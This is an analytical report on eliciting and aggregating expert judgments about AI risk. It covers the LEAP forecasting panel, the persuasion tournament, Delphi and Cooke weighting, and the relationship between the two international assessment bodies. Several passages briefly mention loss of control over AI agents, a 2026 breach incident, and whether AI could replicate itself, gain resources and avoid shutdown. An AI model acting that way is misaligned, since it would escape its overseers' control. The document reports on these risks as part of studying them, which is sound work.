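Nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes on which to test people. Cooke and Goossens would not see this as ruling out their method, because it is meant for quantities that experts cannot measure directly. An expert judging how toxic a chemical is to humans, for example, might be tested with seed questions about its measured effects on other species. But the questions must come from the expert's own field, since doing well on general-knowledge questions does not predict doing well on questions in that field. If no relevant seed questions exist, Cooke and Goossens say, organisers should settle for something less than rational consensus, such as a survey of opinion.

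For AI, the best candidates test one part of the path to harm each. The questions below are invented.

| Seed question | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| How long a task will the next leading model complete reliably? | Judgment about AI capabilities | Whether those capabilities lead to harm |
| In an unpublished trial, how many of 100 novices completed an attack step with AI help? | Judgment about help to attackers | Whether criminals behave like volunteers |
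| How many days did the typical victim of last year's ransomware attacks need to recover? | Judgment about damage | Attacks larger than any so far |

The second kind looks most useful. Developers and government institutes regularly run tests before they publish the results, so experts could predict unpublished results and organisers could score the panel the same day. SaferAI's *Methodology* paper similarly proposes registering predictions of uplift studies before anyone runs them, and calls these studies possibly the least noisy check available. Data on real attacks are harder to use because AI capabilities and criminals' behaviour are both changing, which makes it difficult to separate cause from effect.

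Organisers would also need enough questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that the classical model probably needs more than ten. These should be fairly independent, and questions about AI often are not. Someone who underestimates the general pace of progress will guess too low on ten benchmarks for the same reason. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that the standard score penalises experts too readily in such cases, because it counts one mistaken assumption as several separate misses. The paper's remedy is to calculate the score with a smaller "effective" number of questions.

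Extreme probabilities are even harder to check. A dozen seed questions can show whether an expert allows for one-in-twenty surprises, but organisers would need thousands of questions with known answers to find out whether events that an expert rates at 1 in 1,000 happen that often. Seed questions could therefore help to choose between 33% and 60% for a step in a cyberattack, but they cannot show whether the chance of human extinction is 1% or 0.01%.

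Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects to relying on single probabilities of catastrophe when there is so little evidence, and argues that policymakers have other tools for handling uncertainty. This objection is strong against single probabilities but weaker against separate estimates of each step, for which some evidence exists. Much about these separate estimates is still unsettled. For example, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI capability helps with a particular step in a cyberattack.

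### A panel that answers every month

The other way to test experts is to ask them to forecast near-term events and compare their answers with what happens. Sarma and colleagues report that too few AI forecasts have resolved to judge anyone's calibration yet. They also think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, addresses both problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as a monthly survey of what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why they believe it. In practice, the institute ran eight waves in about eleven months, and it plans to continue for three years.

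At launch, LEAP had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. As questions resolve, it plans to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe, so the early questions would in effect serve as seed questions.

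The experts' disciplines made little difference to their forecasts in the first three waves. Only 7.8% of comparisons between pairs of expert groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Superforecasters matched the experts on 69% of questions about AI progress, and where they differed they usually expected less progress.

By wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that gap had narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first results for a question that the panel had already answered nine months earlier. It asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. These are the average levels people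 expected:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster figures cover 264 people who answered both times, so the modest rise reflects people changing their forecasts rather than a change in who responded. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down. Superforecasters had also come to expect some milestones slightly sooner than experts did. Their median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

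LEAP provides much more information about the speed of AI progress than about its dangers. A government could use it to estimate when AI agents may be able to work alone for a day, but would need another source to assess what those agents might damage.

### Forecasts that events overtook

Participants in Wave 8 also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

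On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts had expected by December had occurred in 18 days. The forecast could still turn out close, but it is for the longest horizon that any model reaches, so the final figure cannot be lower than this result.

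Something similar happened in wave 4, at the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast. The set had only 15 problems, so that score meant solving five.

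The clearest case is from mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median forecast was 60% by 2040. The highest quarter of forecasts were at least 81%, and the lowest quarter were 30% or less. Bazir, writing for the website AIGazine, gives the experts' figure for 2030 as 20%.

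On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check every logical step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

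The Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. The 60% forecast for 2040 gets a respectable 0.16, while the 20% forecast for 2030 gets a poor 0.64. The same experts look good or bad depending on the deadline, so anyone judging the panel needs to score both forecasts.

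One surprise proves little, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But these misses all underestimated AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the same pattern in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The misses probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. A government could still reasonably treat LEAP's median forecasts of AI capabilities as more likely too slow than too fast. It can make that adjustment only because LEAP asked precise questions and published the forecasts before the outcomes were known.

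### A vote share reported as a probability

Even precise questions can have problems. One early LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

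The survey had instead asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A critic pointed out in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of members to call it rapid, should answer 25% for the rapid scenario while believing that it has no chance of happening.

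A co-author first defended the wording, arguing that researchers often use a panel's future verdict to settle questions that have no objective answer. By early December, the institute had corrected the report and its public summary, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that reality most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The same critic thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, because it included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person around eight hours. The author replied that panellists could choose it as the best match even if they expected less, and that some thought it had already come true. If experts disagree that much about what AI can do today, that explains part of their disagreement about 2030.

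Wave 8 still relied on the panel's verdict but asked a better question, which was how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. That answer really is a probability, although the institute's summary defines artificial general intelligence in two ways. In the main text, AI must outperform the 90th percentile of human professionals on most of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. In a footnote, it must beat the top human performance, with no mention of cost.

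## The case for dividing the work among several processes

A single report can't easily both warn governments about a new AI model within weeks and win the agreement of 193 countries. Supporters of dividing the work would have one body report quickly and another seek broad agreement, with each using the other's results.

### The Carnegie and Oxford proposal

Pouget and colleagues made this argument in August 2024, after a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They describe three conflicts. Including more countries builds political support but slows the work. Covering more topics interests more governments but makes a report less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but excludes the latest data, which companies hold. Their proposal consists of six ideas:

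1. No single institution or process can lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks.
2. The UN should publish broad reports, written with deep involvement from governments over cycles of several years.
3. A separate body, led mainly by independent scientists, should report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone.
4. Three organisations could plausibly host that report, though each has weaknesses.
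5. The two processes should coordinate without becoming dependent on each other.
6. The UK-led process behind the International AI Safety Report should continue until others are ready.

The UN track would resemble the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues value the negotiation because the officials involved also meet in other international talks and make policy at home. On the quick track, governments would do little more than endorse the questions. Scientists could then write about uncertain future scenarios, which delegates would be tempted to fight over in a negotiation.

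An article on the OECD's AI website, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, supports the same plan because of timing. The IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, while some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years. Even if human-level AI took twice as long as they expected, a similar body for AI, set up at the IPCC's pace, would have arrived too late.

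The conflict between inclusion and speed is a good reason to have two bodies, but the conflict over company data is a weaker one. Pouget and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary, perhaps a government AI safety institute, that would collect companies' data and remove or combine the sensitive parts before scientists used the data. One assessment body could use such an intermediary as easily as two. Pouget and colleagues also concede that if the world could have only one process, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

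### A home for the quick report

Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts. By "robust" they mean able to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

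The institutes employ technical specialists, but few countries have an institute. The OECD has long published yearly expert reports, but its 38 members are mostly rich and Western-aligned, and China could hardly join as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations, is less politically contentious but often raises money project by project.

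None of the three had taken over by the 2026 edition, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila still ran the secretariat under the temporary arrangement. Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who worked on the 2024 proposal, had joined the writing group. The report could still lose support if the UK government changes its mind, since the AI Security Institute supplies most of the secretariat's staff.

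### Two speeds inside one UN body

While governments were still negotiating the UN Panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested having one institution do both quick and slow work in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Trager was also a core contributor to the 2024 proposal.

In their design, four working groups of 15 to 20 experts would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to the technology, and sustainable development. Each group would report every six months and write papers on urgent topics more quickly. It could release these papers as preliminary drafts once its own members approved them. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would then combine the groups' findings into an annual report, which a council of 40 governments would approve.

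Approval would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. Fourteen governments would have to act together to block a report, whereas a single government can hold up an IPCC summary. A government that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote. These rules would remove much of the delay that makes the IPCC's procedure unattractive for AI.

The same majority could also rewrite the experts' text over their objections. IPCC authors can refuse a sentence that contradicts the evidence, but Morse and colleagues don't give their experts this power. For example, twenty-seven governments that wanted AI investment could soften a well-supported warning. Letting the experts reject inaccurate amendments would fix this without slowing the vote much.

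### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has combined slow and fast expert assessments for decades. Its member governments must review their controls on harmful chemicals at least every four years, using expert assessments. Three panels write full assessments for these reviews: one on the science of ozone, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. The technology panel also reports every year on topics such as substitutes for banned chemicals and requests for exemptions.

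The quicker work proved useful after scientists discovered in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Governments asked the technology panel to investigate, and it reported in 2019, three years before the next full assessment. It concluded that someone had probably resumed producing CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

The ozone panels all serve the same governments under the same treaty, and those governments ask many of the questions that the quick reports answer. No similar arrangement connects the two AI bodies. A four-year-old assessment of the ozone layer is still a usable baseline, while an AI assessment from late 2022 would barely have covered ChatGPT. The ozone precedent therefore supports having both a fast and a slow process, but the slow AI assessments would need to be much more frequent.

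### Dividing by task or by country

Another option is to separate certification, which means deciding whether a piece of evidence is credible, from synthesis, which means weighing credible findings that may conflict. Health policy has a standard system, GRADE, for rating the quality of evidence, so reviewers don't have to invent their own rules each time. AI policy has no established equivalent. The first International AI Safety Report did both jobs, judging sources by their originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations.

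A shared certifier would save the two international bodies from separately vetting the same company reports, but any mistake it made would reach both. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, lead consensus-building. Because NeurIPS already organises peer review on a huge scale, it might be better suited to certifying evidence than to writing for ministers.

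Countries can also share the work. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University describes four models that the UN and its partners have used for other risks:

| Data collected by | Analysis by | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | Climate change (IPCC) | Can overlook local conditions |
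| UN | UN, country by country | Famine warnings | Expensive and hard to coordinate |
| National bodies | National bodies, then the UN | Epidemic risks | Uneven quality and late reports |
| UN | National bodies | Open data portals | May include no evaluation of risk |

Fournier-Tombs expected the Panel to begin with a global assessment and add national ones later. The OECD and UNESCO already run AI policy observatories, which could monitor individual countries for the Panel. She also wanted the Panel to choose measures that stay comparable from year to year, because otherwise governments cannot tell whether their policies reduce risk.

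The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began at the global level, and its first report shows why national data would help. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. A global panel reading published studies cannot fill that gap alone.

### Two annual reports

Governments did not create the slow track that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The UN Panel reports every year, and no government approves its text.

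Pouget and colleagues had warned against something very close to this. They feared that a purely technical, scientist-led UN process would dilute the material on AI risk and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The second fear looks better founded so far, since the Panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, hardly diluted its treatment of risk.

The International AI Safety Report is much closer to the 2024 plan. Independent scientists write it each year, and they narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN Panel. Bengio and colleagues also handed specialist work to others, using new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP surveys, to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. This kind of division has few drawbacks. The writers get numbers from specialists, and the forecasters don't have to survey the whole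 field.

The International AI Safety Report and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now divide the field mostly by subject, but they overlap. The Report has a section on loss of control, which the Panel also chose as the subject of its first brief. Coordination also looks one-sided, since the Panel mentions other expert groups only collectively, calling their work valuable but limited by geography, sector or lack of continuity. In July, about 18 months after the first full International AI Safety Report, the Panel announced "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The claim may be defensible, because the earlier report focused on risks and involved fewer countries, but it does not show ministers how the two fit together.

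The timing helps because governments received two broad surveys in 2026, one in February and one in July, and neither team had to work to a six-month cycle.

### Choosing the convenient report

With two reports available, a government can quote whichever supports its position. A ministry that opposes new rules could cite the February judgment that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. One that wants them could cite the September brief, in which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping one incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today.

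The two findings are compatible, because the Panel defines loss of control more broadly and had evidence from the summer that did not exist in February. But an official looking for a useful quotation has little reason to explain these differences.

Ministries can quote selectively even from a single report, by picking different sentences. The problem would be worse without joint reports, because they could choose among hundreds of separate studies. Two assessments also leave less room for cherry-picking where they agree. Where they disagree, each could include a page explaining how its definitions and findings differ from the other's. Pouget and colleagues worried that pressure to harmonise findings would threaten the quick report's independence, so the page should explain the differences without trying to remove them.

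### Asking the same experts twice

Independent AI experts are scarce. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, 42% of new AI PhDs stayed in academia in 2011, but fewer than 20% did in 2022, when over 70% went to industry. Academics who work on a second international report have less time for the research that both reports need.

So far, the two bodies have mostly drawn on different people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 authors, including advisers, and only four of them are on the 40-member UN Panel: Bengio, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. None of the report's 33 writers is on the Panel. The burden falls on a few prominent people, above all Bengio, who chairs one body, co-chairs the other and, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, also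 belongs to the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

### Agreement between overlapping bodies

The four shared names out of 40 include the most senior scientist on each side, and there are other links. Hoda Heidari, a Panel member, co-wrote the first International AI Safety Report. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, is one of the second report's 92 authors. Mila, which Bengio founded and which supplies staff to the International AI Safety Report, says that several members of its community also contributed to the Panel's report.

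The two bodies also share evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the evidence dilemma, the finding that governance instruments are fragmented, and the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A minister who finds these points in both reports is therefore seeing the same report's claims twice. Both bodies draw on the Forecasting Research Institute, and the Panel's references include a brief on AI deception from the Scientific Advisory Board on which Bengio sits.

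A calculation with invented numbers shows how much independence between bodies can matter. Suppose each of two bodies raises an alarm 80% of the time when a risk is serious and 20% of the time when it is not, and a reader initially gives a 50% chance that the risk is serious. One alarm raises that probability to 80%, and a second, fully independent alarm raises it to 94%. But if the second body repeats the first one's conclusion half the time, the two alarms raise it to only 86%. Nobody has measured how far the real bodies depend on each other.

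Pouget and colleagues recommended some of this overlap. They list shared advisers, experts and staff among the ways to coordinate, because people who work on both reports can pass on findings and align priorities. This is useful, but it makes the reports less able to confirm each other's findings independently. The Panel's defenders can add that 36 of its 40 members are not among the 2026 edition's authors, and that they come from a wider range of countries and disciplines than those authors do.

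Agreement also counts for more when it rests on new evidence. The September brief examined an incident that happened after the February report, so its warning about AI agents added information even though Bengio was involved in both. Readers could judge such cases more easily if each body marked the findings it had taken from the other. Appointing different chairs would remove the most visible link between the bodies but leave the shared advisers in place.

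## Does discussion make expert judgments more accurate?

Experts on the same panel don't make independent judgments, and neither do overlapping panels. The experts have read many of the same papers, and once they start talking they hear the same arguments. Supporters of Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol welcome this exchange because an expert who misread a question or missed a study can correct the mistake. People who prefer to average separate estimates worry that a persuasive colleague will lead everyone to the same wrong answer.

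Discussion can teach the experts on a panel something and also make their errors more similar. Whether the group's average gets better or worse depends on the size of both effects.

### A hundred experts with similar errors

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each expert's error averages zero over many questions and has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The variance of the panel's average is:

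σ² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

The formula comes from adding the n variances, each equal to σ², and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², and dividing by n². As the panel grows, the contribution from the variances shrinks toward zero and the contribution from the covariances approaches rσ², so adding experts cannot reduce the variance of the average below rσ².

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3, or 0.307. Three fully independent experts would give 0.333, so the hundred carry only slightly more information than three. The table shows how many independent experts a panel is worth:

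| Panel size | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Discussion can change both the variance of each expert's error (σ²) and the correlation between experts' errors (r). Suppose ten experts start with an error variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, which gives their average a variance of 19. Discussion then lowers each expert's variance to 64 but raises the correlation to 0.4. The variance of the average rises to about 29, so the panel's average is less accurate even though each expert is more accurate. At a correlation of 0.4, the average would have improved only if discussion had cut each expert's variance below about 41.

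These numbers are invented, and discussion can also lower the correlation. Averaging doesn't remove a misconception that all ten experts start with, but a colleague who knows better might correct it during discussion.

### Delphi against averages and meetings

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with other ways of getting a group answer. Delphi was more accurate than a simple combination of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Against groups that talked freely, it was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

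Delphi beat averaging in 12 of 14 decided comparisons and beat an ordinary meeting in five of six. If Delphi made no difference, it would do at least that well less than 1% of the time against averaging and about 11% of the time against a meeting. The evidence that Delphi beats averaging is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it beats an ordinary meeting is thin. These counts also don't show how large the improvement was.

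Laboratory groups differ a lot from a panel on AI risk. Some were students answering almanac questions, on which nobody had much expertise. Rowe and Wright argue that a Delphi study with proper experts and better feedback might do better than the laboratory versions. This is plausible but needs testing. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with their review, notes that the few validation studies often omit the relevant conditions, which makes it hard to tell which parts of Delphi help.

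A later experiment found less benefit. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) had 227 people answer ten factual questions that required percentage estimates, with 11 groups using each of the four methods. They found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two.

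Graefe and Armstrong chose a task that did not depend on people knowing different things, so participants had little information to share in discussion. In assessing AI risk, by contrast, a malware specialist, a bank regulator and an economist each know things that the others need to estimate the damage from a cyberattack.

*An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989) tested Delphi and three other group techniques on existing work groups, which made four real sales forecasts. All four techniques were more accurate than the average of the members' first forecasts, which were biased. This suggests that colleagues corrected some of one another's bias. Unlike experts on AI catastrophe, though, sales teams soon learn the true figures.

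Delphi also keeps some of the social pressure it is supposed to remove. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panellists may be swayed by a colleague's confidence even when it reflects status more than expertise. Anonymity may not prevent this, because a comment can sound confident without a name on it. Organisers could easily guard against this by publishing the first-round average beside the final one, so that readers can see how discussion changed it and later check which was more accurate.

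### Cooke's weights on held-back questions

Cooke's performance weights can improve a panel's combined judgment without changing any expert's answers. To test the weights fairly, researchers score them on seed questions that were not used to calculate them.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They set the experts' weights using 80% of the questions, scored the results on the other 20%, and averaged over all such splits. Performance weights beat equal weights on 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result that strong would occur about one time in a thousand.

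The overall score multiplies calibration by informativeness, and performance weights scored higher only because they were more informative. Their information score was about double that of equal weights, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high, meaning that their ranges were narrower but matched the true answers less well. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, because experts on a single panel typically differ by several orders of magnitude in calibration. The narrower ranges are probably worth the loss for a routine estimate, but a government assessing a possible catastrophe may prefer the wider equal-weight ranges, since overconfidence could do far more harm than vagueness.

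Earlier tests were less favourable, and researchers disagree about why. The first, by Robert Clemen, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better on 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 panels and found a significant advantage, then to 40 panels and found none.

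Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is a correct 50%. Removing one tail leaves tosses that give the first expert four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the removed tail. The test thus gives more weight to whoever did badly on the removed question. Over ten tosses, this makes performance weighting look about a hundred times worse than it is.

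Although the example is extreme, the bias is real, and holding back more questions for testing reduces it. Eggstaff and colleagues scored every possible split of the questions for 62 panels and found a significant advantage for performance weights. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions, although these predictions reuse the same panels' answers and are far from independent.

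Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the test of 33 panels, so the last evidence presented here comes from his side of the dispute. The results also vary between panels, and on one of the 33, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how the researchers divided the questions. The strongest argument for testing experts at all is how much their scores differ. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Discussion might improve the worst expert's judgments, but if that person is also the most confident speaker, it might make everyone else's less accurate.

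### Four months of persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to find out what happens when people with different kinds of expertise argue about AI and other threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risk. They went through four stages:

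1. Each person forecast alone and wrote down reasons.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could debate, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Participants voted for the teammates who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

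Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the final median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The first row contains the tournament estimates that the 272-expert study compared with its own much higher figures.

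*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, gives the starting estimates for extinction by 2100 as 6% among the AI experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. The gap therefore halved in percentage points, but the experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. The superforecasters had moved slightly further from the experts' original estimate. Karger calls persuasion "largely a wash" and says the experts may have become less worried because AI safety was getting more attention in the news.

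The two groups did agree about natural threats such as asteroids, whose risks scientists can estimate from historical data. Both put the chance of extinction from these threats by 2100 at around 0.004%. This agreement makes it less likely that the experts simply exaggerate every danger, although it doesn't show which group is right about AI.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

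Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One said they had waited more than a week for replies and hardly got to know their team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements properly. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views and so harder to persuade.

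### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
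| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but on the Olympiad even their forecast earns a very poor Brier score of 0.84.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

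Across all 38 questions, the groups were equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to many questions being about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. That explanation is fair, but it also means that such questions give experts little chance to show what they know.

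Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, and there is weak evidence that medians beat the no-change rule, though not the trend. A median removes errors that differ from person to person, but it could not correct the Olympiad forecast because almost everyone had erred in the same direction.

These scores do not show whether discussion improved accuracy, because every team went through the same stages. One way to check is to compare the first private forecasts with the final ones on these 38 questions. If both were equally accurate, the months of debate would have added little except written reasons.

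The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, but all the correlations were close to zero. One likely reason, which Morris gives in writing with the institute, is that the two groups often agreed about the near future even when they disagreed about extinction. When both groups make the same forecast, the outcome can't show which group to trust. The institute also hopes to learn from the beliefs of the most accurate members of its newer panel, LEAP, and may face the same problem there.

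### Eight weeks with the other side

Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive form of discussion, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

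A sceptical group and a worried group forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

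Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

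That average is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If it did occur, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to roughly 1%. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their estimates. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 demonstrated at least part of the danger, so asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

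Much of the remaining disagreement concerned timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population.

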